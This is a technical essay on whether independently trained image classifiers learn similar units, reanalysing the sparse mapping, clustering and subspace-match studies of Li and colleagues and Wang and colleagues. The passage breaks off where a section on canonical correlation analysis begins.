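The scaling symmetry of ReLU networks explains how a unit can be larger in one network without changing what the network computes, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorem allows for the same freedom. But Li and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which makes some scales cheaper than others. If a unit's incoming weights have total size *a* and its outgoing weights *b*, multiplying the first by *k* and dividing the second by *k* gives a penalty proportional to

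$$k^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{k^2},$$

which is lowest when the two sizes are equal. In a plain ReLU network trained for long enough, exact copies that later layers use in the same way should therefore end up at about the same scale. The large difference between the horizontal-line units may mean that later layers use them differently, that training stopped before the scales had settled, or that the units are less alike than their pictures suggest.

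## How many units does it take to predict one unit in another network?

A Net1 unit with no close match in Net2 may still correspond to several Net2 units together, and the same holds in the other direction. Li and colleagues looked for such relationships by training mapping layers, each of which predicts one layer of Net2 from the same layer of Net1.

### From one partner to a weighted sum

For a convolutional layer, the mapping layer is a 1 × 1 convolution. Its window covers a single position, so it predicts a Net2 unit's activation from the Net1 activations at the same position, and it uses the same weights at every position. If $x_i$ is the activation of Net1's unit *i* and the layer has *s* units, the prediction for Net2's unit *j* is

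$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{s} w_{ji}\,x_i .$$

The weights form a square matrix $W$ with 9,216 entries for conv1 and 147,456 for each of conv3 and conv4. The mapping layer cannot use neighbouring positions, so if two units detect the same edge a few pixels apart, it cannot directly correct for the shift.

Li and colleagues left both networks unchanged and trained only $W$, to minimise

$$E(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ji}| .$$

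$E(W)$ is the squared prediction error. The other term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Statisticians call this combination the LASSO. When λ is zero, a prediction can use every unit in the layer, and as λ grows, fewer weights remain nonzero.

One-to-one matching is a special case of this model. It corresponds to a permutation matrix, in which each row and each column contains a single one and otherwise zeros, so that each Net2 unit gets its prediction from one Net1 unit. For standardised activations, the average squared error of such a prediction depends only on the correlation *c* between the two units:

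$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_j - z_i)^2\big] = 1 + 1 - 2c = 2(1 - c).$$

The permutation matrix with the smallest total error is therefore the one with the largest sum of correlations, which is the matching that Li and colleagues had already computed. If the single weight can take any value, the best choice is *c*, and the error falls to 1 − *c*². Adding more inputs can lower this error but cannot raise it.

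The L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero because its pull on a weight does not fade as the weight shrinks. With one standardised input, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - 2cw + w^2\big) + \kappa|w| ,$$

where κ is the penalty's strength relative to the variance of one unit. For a positive correlation, the best weight is *c* − κ if *c* is larger than κ, and zero otherwise. With κ = 0.25, an input with a correlation of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.45, and an input with a correlation of 0.2 gets none. The penalty thus discards weak inputs and also shrinks the weights of strong ones, so a LASSO prediction is somewhat worse than the best prediction from the same inputs.

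### What a loss of 0.5 means

These are the prediction losses, excluding the penalty term, that Li and colleagues report after 4,500 training steps. They also tried λ = 10⁻⁵, which gave losses between those in the first two columns.

| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² | λ = 10⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
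| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

In conv1, the loss hardly changes up to λ = 10⁻³ and then jumps from 0.172 to 0.484. In conv4, it goes from 0.478 without a penalty to 0.477 and then 0.489. The conv4 loss probably changes so little because the mapping predicted poorly even without a penalty, not because it tolerates any amount of sparsity.

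Before training the mapping layer, Li and colleagues shifted each channel to a mean of zero and rescaled it to a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where *N* is the number of activations the whole layer produces for one image (290,400 in conv1). Without this step, the most active units would have dominated the error, and the mapping would have fit the rest poorly. After scaling, each of the *N* activations has a variance of 1/*N*, so their squares add up to about 1 per image. A mapping layer whose weights are all zero always predicts the mean, so its squared error is about 1.

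The losses in the table level off near 0.5 instead of 1. Li and colleagues trained with Caffe but do not name the loss function. Caffe's standard squared-error loss, described in its *Euclidean Loss Layer* documentation, divides the sum of squares by twice the number of examples. If they used it, predicting nothing would give a loss of 0.5. The right-hand columns support this inference, since the heaviest penalties should remove every weight and the losses there lie between 0.477 and 0.518.

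The same assumptions explain the jump in conv1. Each unit accounts for 1/*s* of the layer's total variance, so the relative strength κ of a penalty λ is λ*s*. In conv1, κ is about 0.1 at λ = 10⁻³ and 0.96 at λ = 10⁻². The heavier penalty removes any single input with a correlation below 0.96, leaving only near-perfect copies. In the wider layers, κ at 10⁻² is between 2.6 and 3.8, and since no correlation can exceed 1, the penalty would remove even an exact copy. The two right-hand columns therefore contain almost no information about the networks. Li and colleagues expected their scaling to make penalties roughly comparable between layers, but by this calculation λ = 10⁻³ is four times as strong in conv3 and conv4 as in conv1.

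If predicting nothing gives a loss of 0.5, a mapping with loss *E* explains a share 1 − 2*E* of the variance in Net2's activations, averaged over units. Without a penalty, this share is 66% in conv1, 26% in conv2, 13% in conv3, 4% in conv4 and 3% in conv5. The last two figures are within the uncertainty of the baseline. In conv5, the mapping without a penalty apparently did no better than predicting nothing, since its loss (0.484) is slightly higher than that of the mapping with the heaviest penalty (0.477).

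### An unfinished fit

A mild penalty lowered the prediction error in all five layers, in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423. This is unexpected because a penalty should never reduce the error on the data used for fitting, since fitting without one could produce the same weights or better ones.

The mappings without a penalty probably had higher error because training stopped before they reached their best weights. Penalties can also lower the error on new data by preventing overfitting, but overfitting is implausible here. Each prediction in conv5 has 256 weights, and every image supplies 169 positions, so even one image per training step would give 760,500 samples.

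As a second check, the one-to-one matching gives a minimum share of variance that a linear mapping should explain. A mapping that used only each unit's one-to-one partner, with their correlation *c* as its weight, would explain the average of *c*², which is never less than the square of the average *c*. The table compares this minimum, calculated from the average correlations in Li and colleagues' notebook, with the share explained by the mappings they trained.

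| Layer | No penalty | Best penalty | One partner per unit, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 66% | 68% | 44% |
| conv2 | 26% | 33% | 26% |
| conv3 | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| conv4 | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| conv5 | 3% | 13% | 14% |

In conv3, conv4 and conv5, a mapping that could use every unit in the layer predicted less than single partners would have. The networks themselves cannot explain this shortfall, because a fully trained mapping could at least match the single partners by using only them. In conv5, the mapping fell short of the single partners at every penalty tested.

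Li and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand why these layers performed poorly. They thought the representations might be unique to each network, or training might have found a poor mapping, and they left the three layers out of their further analysis. The comparison with single partners shows that poor training was at least part of the problem, but it does not show how well a good mapping would have performed.

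*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty to poor local minima, weights that no small change can improve although better ones exist elsewhere. That can't be quite right for this objective, because the squared error of a linear layer and the L1 penalty are both convex functions of the weights, so any local minimum is also a global one. Slow progress is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, one batch of images at a time. According to a comment in Caffe's *euclidean_loss_layer.hpp*, the file that defines the loss, SGD is certainly not the best way to solve linear least-squares problems.

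Correlations between units and the scaling of the activations would both have slowed SGD further. When units in a layer are correlated, some weighted sums of them barely vary, and SGD takes a very long time to correct the weights along those directions. The weights' random starting values persist there and add noise to the predictions. A mild penalty pulls these values towards zero, which would explain why it helped. The scaling divides each unit's contribution to the loss by *s*, so at a given learning rate, an input with a given correlation moves its weight only a quarter as far per step in conv3 and conv4 as in conv1. Li and colleagues had chosen the scaling partly so that they could use one learning rate for all layers.

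Least squares without a penalty can be solved directly, without SGD. The best weights are $A^{+}B$, where the rows of $A$ hold one network's activations, the rows of $B$ hold the other's, and $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. Csiszárik and colleagues computed this solution and used it as the starting point for further training, which they found more reliable than starting from random weights. Thobani and colleagues later succeeded in predicting AlexNet-type networks from one another, at least before the nonlinearity, which also suggests that the middle layers of Li and colleagues' networks had more in common than their mappings showed.

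### Why 4.7 and 2.5 units do not rank the layers

For conv1, Li and colleagues chose λ = 10⁻²·⁶ (about 0.0025) as a good compromise between sparsity and accuracy. The mapping used an average of 4.7 Net1 units to predict each Net2 unit, counting only weights clearly above zero, and had a loss of 0.235. For conv2 they chose λ = 10⁻³, which left an average of 2.5 units and a loss of 0.392.

The conv1 and conv2 mappings differ too much in accuracy to show that conv2 units have simpler counterparts than conv1 units. On the 0.5 baseline, the conv1 mapping explains 53% of the variance and the conv2 mapping 22%. A unit that is hard to predict keeps few weights, because few inputs correlate with it strongly enough to pass the penalty's cut-off. The difference in λ between the layers matters less than it seems to, because the same λ is stricter in the wider layer. The resulting cut-offs are similar,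 at 0.24 in conv1 and 0.26 in conv2.

A fairer comparison would count the inputs needed to reach a fixed accuracy, such as explaining half the variance, but none of the conv2 mappings came close to that level.

The counts may also be too low. The statistician Hui Zou lists as a limitation of the LASSO its tendency to pick one variable from a group and ignore the others. If Net1 had six near-copies of a face unit, the mapping could predict Net2's face units from one of them and give the other five no weight. The average of 4.7 therefore estimates how many units are enough for a prediction, and the number that carry the relevant information could be larger. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed a different penalty that tends to keep or drop strongly correlated inputs together, but Li and colleagues did not try it.

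Several inputs seem to help in conv1. The mapping with a mild penalty explains 68% of the variance there, while one-to-one partners, whose correlations average 0.66, must explain well under 66%. They would reach 66% only if every correlation were exactly 0 or 1, and many lie in between.

In conv2, the evidence for few-to-one relationships is much weaker. The mapping with 2.5 inputs explains 22%, less than the 26% that single partners with suitable weights would explain. Part of the shortfall arises because the LASSO shrinks every weight. Li and colleagues could have removed this effect by refitting the selected inputs' weights without a penalty, but they do not report doing so.

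Researchers still use sparse maps like these to relate training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a language model from six seeds and used such maps to translate features between runs.

### Grouping units across the two networks

Each mapping weight relates one Net1 unit to one Net2 unit. If several Net1 units help to predict the same several Net2 units, the two sets might span a common subspace. Li and colleagues used two clustering methods to look for such sets.

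The hierarchical method works on the mapping weights. It starts from a table that covers the units of both networks,

$$B = \begin{bmatrix} I & W \\ W^{\top} & I \end{bmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For conv1, $B$ has 192 rows and 192 columns. The algorithm finds the largest entry off the diagonal, joins those two units into a group, and repeats. To compare two groups, it averages the entries for all pairs with one unit in each. After 191 merges, everything is in one group, and the order of the merges forms a tree.

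Suppose Net1 has units A and B, Net2 has units a and b, and the weights are 0.9 for A–a, 0.6 for B–b, 0.3 for A–b and 0.2 for B–a. The algorithm joins A with a, then B with b. The similarity between these two groups is 0.125, the average over four pairs: A–B (0), A–b (0.3), B–a (0.2) and a–b (0). The two groups merge next if no other pair of groups has a higher similarity.

In conv1, most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network. Li and colleagues describe these pairs as most predictive of each other, but the method makes such mixed pairs likely. All entries in $B$ between different units of the same network are zero, so as long as positive weights remain, the first two units to join must come from different networks. The lower left block of $B$ also repeats the weights for predicting Net2 from Net1, so $B$ contains no information about predicting Net1 from Net2.

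The larger groups are more informative. Li and colleagues display two from conv1, each with four Net1 units and four Net2 units, and describe them as four-dimensional subspaces that both networks span. The weights show that the units in such a group help to predict one another across networks, but not how accurately the four units on one side reconstruct the four on the other, which Wang and colleagues later measured with a formal test. Li and colleagues also note that the algorithm never revises a merge, so an early choice can lead to a poor grouping later.

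The spectral method uses correlations instead of mapping weights, and it includes correlations within each network as well as between them. It treats all the units as points in a graph and connects two units if their correlation exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 in conv2. The aim is to cut the graph into groups with strong connections inside them and weak ones between them. To find the cuts, the method gives each unit *j* a number $f_j$, so that the sum over all connected pairs

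$$\sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\,(f_j - f_k)^2$$

is small, where $w_{jk}$ is the correlation between units *j* and *k*. Strongly connected units then receive similar numbers. The best such numberings are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. With *k* of them, each unit has *k* coordinates, and a standard algorithm called *k*-means sorts units with similar coordinates into *k* groups.

Li and colleagues asked for 40 groups in conv1 and 100 in each of the other layers, then split the groups that were too large. This produced 43 groups in conv1 and between 113 and 155 in each of the other layers. The method can join similar units from the same network before linking them to units in the other, so a group can contain different numbers of units from each network. The green-object group in conv2, for example, consists of units 89, 90, 134 and 226 in Net1 and units 2, 39 and 83 in Net2. In conv1,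 one group contained detectors for edges at 135° from both networks, and two separate groups contained detectors for edges at 45°.

The method relies on pairwise correlations, so it tends to group units that resemble each other and can miss a subspace whose units are individually dissimilar. If a Net1 unit were the sum of 26 uncorrelated Net2 units with equal variance, its correlation with each would be just under 0.2, and the graph would not connect it to any of them.

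Both methods also return groups even for networks with nothing in common. Li and colleagues judged the groups partly by comparing pictures of what activates their units. They did not report how coherent the groups would look if the pairing between the networks were random.

### Are the first two layers partly local?

In a 2016 talk on the study, Li and colleagues opened with the "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, and asked whether the codes in trained networks are local or distributed. They concluded that conv1 and conv2 use a mix of a local and a slightly distributed code. They ruled out a fully distributed code because a penalty of 10⁻³ removed most of the mapping weights in these two layers without making the predictions much worse.

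The argument for a slightly distributed code depends on individual units, but the published losses are averages over whole layers. To support it, one would want to know how many units have a weak best partner but can be predicted well from a few units together. Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two Net2 units in conv1, each of which needs only three Net1 units, but do not count how many others are like them. An average of 4.7 inputs could mean that most units need about five, or that many need one or two and a minority need twenty.

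The claim that a few units in one network can predict a unit in another is still reasonable for conv1. Many conv1 units have close partners, and weighted sums of units explain more of the variance than single partners can. For conv2, the sparse mapping is too inaccurate to support the claim.

The case against a fully distributed code is also weaker than the nearly equal losses suggest. In conv1, the sparse mapping at λ = 10⁻³ matched a dense mapping that had not finished training, and a better dense mapping would have been harder to match. The version with 4.7 inputs explains 53% of the variance, compared with 68% for the best mapping in the table. Some of that difference is due to shrinkage, but some may come from a part of the code that is spread over many units.

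Csiszárik and colleagues repeated the sparsity experiment on a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They fitted sparse mappings between two training runs by minimizing squared error, fed the mapped activations into the rest of the second network, and measured how well it still classified. Accuracy fell drastically once about 80–90% of the weights were zero, which leaves roughly 6 to 13 inputs per unit in the network's widest layers, which have 64 units. The mappings of Li and colleagues were sparser, with 95% of the weights at zero in conv1 (4.7 inputs out of 96) and 99% in conv2 (2.5 out of 256). Mappings trained to preserve the classification tolerated more sparsity, so part of the drop came from the squared-error objective. Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that some sparse alignment is possible but that the relationship between two networks is typically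 not combinatorial, meaning that it can't be reduced to pairing up units. Their networks and measure of success differ from those of Li and colleagues, but the result makes it less likely that a handful of inputs captures everything the later layers use.

Larger comparisons provide evidence for the local part of the mix. Yamins and Nayebi summarise recent work on many vision models as finding one-to-one and soft-matching scores meaningfully above chance. Li and colleagues had no baseline for how well units would match if one network's axes were arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* later tested this by gradually changing one network's basis.

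A few-to-one relationship can also arise when one of the two networks has a purely local code. In Longon and colleagues' example, a unit mixes three features that each have their own unit in the other network, so those three units together predict the mixed unit perfectly. Li and colleagues' criterion would count this as a slightly distributed code, although the features are distributed only in the network with the mixed unit. Predicting in the reverse direction would reveal this asymmetry, because the mixed unit alone explains only a third of the variance of each separate unit. Li and colleagues report mappings only from Net1 to Net2, so their results cannot distinguish a code that is distributed in one network from one that is distributed in both.

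When both networks mix features in their units, a linear mapping can miss features they share. Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate one network's features, then predicted the other network's units from them. These features gave better predictions than the first network's own units did, both in small artificial networks and in image classifiers. The improvement appeared only when they separated the predicting network's features and left the target units as they were. Some of the variance that Li and colleagues' mappings failed to explain may therefore come from features that Net1 also had, but in mixtures that no weighted sum of its units could separate.

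## Do groups of units in two networks span the same subspace?

Wang and colleagues considered the clustering methods of 2015 somewhat heuristic. They replaced them with a formal definition of when two groups of units match and algorithms that find the matches.

### When do two groups match?

Both networks process the same *d* images. A unit's activation vector lists its *d* activations, one per image. A convolutional unit has many activations per image, so Wang and colleagues drew *d* of them at random to form the vector, repeated the draw several times and averaged the resulting scores.

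A group's subspace is the span of its units' activation vectors. Spans are natural to compare because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of these activations. That layer also adds a constant to each sum, but the subspaces are compared without correcting for constants, so two units that differ only by a constant do not match exactly.

Suppose there are only two images. One network has units with activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has units with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). (A ReLU would not output −0.71, but it makes the geometry easier to see.) The multiple of (0.71, 0.71) closest to (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away. Every other pairing gives the same distance, so no unit matches a single unit in the other network to within 0.5. Yet each network's two units span the whole plane, and (1, 0) is 0.71 times the sum of the other network's two vectors.

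With two images, almost any two units span the plane, even in unrelated networks, so the comparison is informative only if there are more images than units. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a measure unaffected by any invertible mixing of units cannot distinguish representations that have at least as many independent units as there are examples. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because they used whole validation sets and their convolutional layers have at most 512 units.

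Real activations never match exactly, so the definition includes a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. Let $z_x$ be the activation vector of unit *x*. A group *X* in one network and a group *Y* in the other form an ε-approximate match if every *x* in *X* satisfies

$$\min_{z \,\in\, \mathrm{span}(Y)} \lVert z_x - z \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert z_x \rVert ,$$

and every unit in *Y* satisfies the same condition with respect to the span of *X*. At ε = 0, the two spans must be identical.

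At most ε² of a unit's squared activation can go unexplained, so a tolerance ε of 0.15 allows about 2%, 0.3 allows 9%, and 0.5 allows 25%. For two single units, ε = 0.3 requires a cosine of at least 0.95 between their activation vectors. The cosine is a correlation computed without subtracting the averages. By this conversion, Li and colleagues' correlation threshold of 0.5 would correspond to an ε of about 0.87.

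### The largest match and the smallest ones

Adding units to a group can only enlarge its span, so a unit that was close enough to the span before is still close enough afterwards. Two matches therefore always combine into a larger match. Combining all the matches between two layers gives the maximum match, which contains every other. If it consists of the groups $X^*$ and $Y^*$, and the full layers are $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$, the maximum matching similarity is the share of all units that belong to it:

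$$s(\varepsilon) = \frac{|X^*| + |Y^*|}{|\mathcal{X}| + |\mathcal{Y}|} .$$

This score is 1 both for a layer of one-to-one copies and for a layer that matches only as a whole. To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues define a simple match as one that is not a union of smaller matches. Their decomposition theorem shows that every match is a union of simple matches. Many simple matches with one unit on each side would mean that the networks have learned similar units. If all the simple matches are large, the networks are similar only at the level of large groups of units.

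Simple matches can overlap, and one can contain another, so they do not divide a layer into separate blocks. In an example from Wang and colleagues' supplement, one network has units (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two copies of (1, 0) form a simple match. All four units together form another, because (0, 1) and (1, 1) match only when the (1, 0) units are included.

At ε = 0, if no unit in a layer is a weighted sum of the others, each unit in the maximum match has exactly one smallest match that contains it, so there are at most as many simple matches as units. With a positive tolerance, the number can become very large. Wang and colleagues prove that it stays small under two conditions, one of which forbids distances just above the tolerance. Even if all groups within a network are at right angles to each other, this condition requires that no unit lie between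 ε and 3ε from any span in the other network. At ε = 0.3, it rules out all distances from 0.3 to 0.9, and real networks are very unlikely to satisfy it.

### Pruning a layer down to its maximum match

The algorithm for the maximum match starts with all the units in both layers. It removes every unit of one network that is too far from the span of the other network's remaining units, then does the same in the opposite direction, and alternates until there are no more units to remove. Each removal shrinks a span, so units kept in one round may be removed in a later one.

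An invented example with four units per network and four images shows such a chain:

| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the start, the network with the capital letters can reconstruct all of the other network's units exactly, since a = A, b = B + C, c = D − B − C and d = 2D − B − C. With ε = 0.3, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

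1. It checks A to D against the span of a to d. Units A and D pass, because D = b + c. Units B and C fail with a relative distance of 0.71, because images 2 and 3 always get equal values in the other network.
2. It checks a to d against the span of A and D. Unit a passes. Without B and C, the relative distances of b, c and d from this span are 0.58, 0.82 and 0.33, so all three fail.
3. It checks A and D against a alone. Unit D now fails, although it passed in step 1.

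Only A and a remain, so the similarity is 2/8, or 25%. The algorithm never removes a unit in the maximum match. It finishes quickly because every round but the last removes at least one unit.

The example also shows a weakness of the maximum match. The two networks share a three-dimensional subspace, the entire span of a to d, but the maximum match covers only one of these dimensions. The shared pattern B + C does not count because it is not a unit in the network with the capital letters. A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper raised a similar case, in which a weighted sum of all the units in one layer equals a weighted sum of all the units in the other, but no smaller groups match.

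The score therefore depends on which axes the units use. Replacing B and C with B + C and B − C leaves their span unchanged, but the algorithm then removes only B − C, and the similarity rises from 25% to 88%. Invertible linear transformations like this one preserve the span of a whole layer but can change the spans of groups within it, and the test is a search for matches among those groups. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the measure as unaffected by such transformations because they leave subspaces unchanged, but that is true only of the whole layer's span.

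To find simple matches, Wang and colleagues run the pruning algorithm repeatedly. They pick a unit, start from the maximum match and try deleting the other units one at a time, pruning again after each deletion. They keep a deletion only if the chosen unit survives the pruning. The result is a smallest match that contains the chosen unit, although with a positive tolerance there may be other such matches. In the experiments they ran a randomised version of this procedure from every unit, so the published distributions of match sizes are estimates from a sample.

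### Low scores in most convolutional layers

Wang and colleagues tested two newer families of image classifier, VGG and ResNet. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers with small 3 × 3 kernels, while ResNets have shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. They trained networks from both families on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 91.1% for the eleven-layer VGG11 to 95.3% for ResNet34, and also trained VGG16 on ImageNet. Each experiment used five networks with different seeds, and they averaged the maximum matching similarity over all ten pairs. The scores varied little from pair to pair, so the result does not depend on an unusual pair.

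Most convolutional layers had very low similarity, almost zero in the deeper networks. Layers near the input scored higher, and in some networks so did layers near the output.

The scores depend heavily on the tolerance ε. *Transferred Discrepancy* (Feng, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), co-authored by Liwei Wang, the first author of the 2018 study, describes the 2018 similarities as very small for ε up to 0.3. A reviewer of the 2018 study's submitted version, which covered only VGG networks on CIFAR-10, pointed out that the lower layers reached high similarity only at ε = 0.5, and asked how to interpret ε and how much similarity should count as similar. The definition settles neither question, and the other network may still reproduce most of what a layer's units do even if the layer scores low at ε = 0.3.

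Wang and colleagues then measured the sizes of simple matches in two layers, using a different tolerance for each:

| Layer | ε | Units of one network in the maximum match | Sizes of simple matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the input | 0.300 | 44 | up to about 40 |
| Near the output | 0.152 | 118 | about 85 to 110 |

These numbers come from the plot in the published version of Wang and colleagues' study. In both layers, they found very few small simple matches. They concluded that almost no single unit, or small set of units, learns a similar representation, even near the input or output. Their supplement shows a few small matches from two fully connected layers, with the nine images that most strongly activate each unit. The reviewer who had asked about ε found these pictures compelling.

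The conclusion about single units goes further than the evidence. In one of their proofs, Wang and colleagues construct two layers in which large simple matches coexist with close one-to-one counterparts. With 64 units per layer and ε = 0.3, each unit has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.91, but their relative distance is 0.42, which is too large for a match. Each unit also overlaps very slightly with every other unit in the other network. These overlaps add up as groups grow, and the distance falls to 0.3 once a group has 32 units on each side. The smallest matches therefore contain half of each layer, and there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ of them. A plot of match sizes would show no small matches, even though every unit has a close counterpart.

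Real layers need not resemble this construction, but it shows that a lack of small matches at a strict tolerance is evidence only against very close copies. Wang and colleagues could have tested for looser copies by showing how the match sizes change as ε increases.

### Similarity at the two ends of the network

Wang and colleagues discount the higher scores near the output as a consequence of the labels. They argue that two accurate networks must produce similar outputs, and since each output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, these layers must be similar too. The VGG16 networks trained on ImageNet had no such similarity near the output, which they attribute to the networks' relatively low accuracy. But these networks were also trained on a different dataset, with 1000 classes instead of 10, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

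The argument also covers only part of the layer. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so identical outputs require agreement in at most ten directions of the last hidden layer. If that layer has 512 units, two networks could agree in those ten directions and differ in the other 502. Whole units can match only if most of their activity lies along the shared directions. The shared part may be about this small, since Kornblith and colleagues found that two CIFAR-10 networks shared a subspace of roughly ten dimensions in the layer before the output.

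Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the input to the shared images and the small kernels. A 3 × 3 kernel applied to three colours has only 27 weights, so before the ReLU, all 64 units in the first layer of a VGG network are weighted sums of the same 27 input values, plus a constant. Two such layers would normally span the same space even if their weights were random. The ReLU breaks this exact agreement, and Wang and colleagues generally measured activations after it, but much of the overlap could remain. High similarity in the first layer is therefore weak evidence of convergent learning.

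Attributing the similarity at the output to the labels does less damage to the case for convergence, because both networks still learned that similarity. Training on the same images and labels is the most obvious reason to expect convergence at all. The lack of small matches near the output is a better reason to doubt that individual units correspond there, though the problem with strict tolerances applies to this evidence.

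### Two untrained networks also match

The scores need a baseline because some similarity may arise without learning. A reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper asked for such a "null hypothesis" and suggested comparing a trained network with an untrained one. The supplement reports that comparison and one between two untrained networks.

The two untrained networks were similar to some extent, while a trained and an untrained network differed much more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks are similar because all their weights come from the same distribution, which makes their units samples from one population. A large enough set of random units can span much the same space as another such set, even when individual units differ.

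A score above zero is therefore evidence of learning only if it is higher than the score of an untrained pair in the same layer at the same tolerance. Wang and colleagues do not make this comparison when they interpret the trained scores. If the untrained similarity extends to the middle layers, where trained pairs scored almost zero, training must have lowered the score there. Two networks that started with similar spans would then have specialised in different ways, or at least along different axes.

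### Different representations or the wrong measure?

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks learned completely different representations or whether subspace match is a poor measure of similarity. In the first case, they ask how anyone can interpret a network whose features change with every seed.

Johnson (2019) soon criticized the measure in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*. He argues that two networks can produce identical outputs even though their hidden layers have no match, because later weights can compensate for differences in earlier ones. This is true, but it shows only that networks can reach the same answer in different ways, which a measure of hidden layers ought to detect. He also argues that unmatched groups can span isomorphic subspaces, meaning that an invertible linear map turns one into the other,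 and that such representations should perhaps count as identical. But any two subspaces of the same dimension are isomorphic, so by this standard a unit for faces and a unit for wheels would count as the same representation, since each spans a line.

The requirement that whole units match is a more serious problem, because it can hide a large shared subspace, as in the example with A to D. Feng and colleagues provide evidence that does not depend on this requirement. They trained two ResNet32 networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and looked for the weighted sum of units in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other. They then looked for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The correlations within the pairs are called canonical correlations and are written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from highest to lowest. In the layer before the output, only a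 small fraction of them exceeded 0.6, and some were close to zero. Most directions in one network had no close counterpart in the other, even when any weighted sum of units was allowed.

Feng and colleagues also prove a limit on subspace match from these values. They consider a version in which uncorrelated mixtures with equal variance replace each network's units. If both layers have *p* units, the expected similarity is at most *k*/*p*, where *k* is the largest number for which

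$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; k\,(1 - \varepsilon^2) .$$

For *k* units to match, the *k* best squared correlations must average at least 1 − ε², which is 0.91 at ε = 0.3. Suppose a layer has 64 directions, ten with a correlation of 0.98 and the rest with 0.4. The first ten squared correlations average 0.96, but adding an eleventh lowers the average to 0.89, so at most 10 of the 64 units, or 16%, can match. Feng and colleagues conclude that the very low similarities reported in 2018 follow naturally from having few high correlations.

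The theorem does not strictly apply to the 2018 scores, because Wang and colleagues compared the original units. If those units vary mostly along the few well-matched directions, they can pass the test even when most directions have no counterpart. This could explain why some layers near the output scored fairly high in 2018 even though Feng and colleagues found few high correlations in such a layer.

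The low correlations only partly support the view that the representations really differ. The two networks closely share some directions, so "completely different" is too strong. Canonical correlations also weight every direction equally, even if the activations barely vary along it, and some of the unmatched directions may contribute almost nothing to what either network computes.

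## Why did different measures give different answers?

Wang and colleagues reported near-zero scores in 2018, but most other comparisons from the same period found more agreement, even though they often used similar networks and images. In these other comparisons, researchers joined parts of different networks together, compared whole layers by their best-correlated directions, or rotated one network's activations onto another's.

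### Joining two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested whether one network could use another's early layers. They took the first layers of an ImageNet classifier, passed their output through a new linear layer, called a stitching layer, and fed the result into the remaining layers of AlexNet. They trained only the stitching layer, so that the combined network would classify images correctly.

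AlexNet on its own misclassified 43% of the validation images. The combined network also misclassified 43% when the join came after conv1, 46% when it came after conv2, conv3 or conv4, and 50% after conv5. Without a stitching layer, the error exceeded 99%, as expected if the two networks' units are in different orders.

The conv4 result differs sharply from the 2015 unit matching, in which only 8% of conv4 units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. One reason is that a stitching layer only has to supply what the later layers need for classification, without having to reproduce the other network's activations. In a related experiment with upside-down images, Lenc and Vedaldi trained some linear maps to reproduce activations and others to preserve the classification. From conv3 onwards, the maps trained for classification led to fewer classification errors, even though they reproduced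 the activations less accurately.

Their two ImageNet networks differed slightly in structure as well as in weights. That should only make stitching harder, so it does not weaken the evidence for compatibility. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, later stitched networks that differed only in seed. On CIFAR-10, this added at most about three percentage points to the error.

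A stitching layer trained on labels might learn part of the task, which would make unrelated networks look compatible. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching the early layers of an untrained network to the later layers of a trained one. The error rose sharply, especially when the join was deep in the network. Successful stitching is therefore good evidence that a layer in one run contains the information that the later layers of another run use. It is much weaker evidence that the two runs learned the same units, because the stitching layer can mix units freely and discard whatever the later layers do not use.

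### Canonical correlation

Raghu and colleagues and Morcos and colleagues compared whole layers by canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which has four steps:

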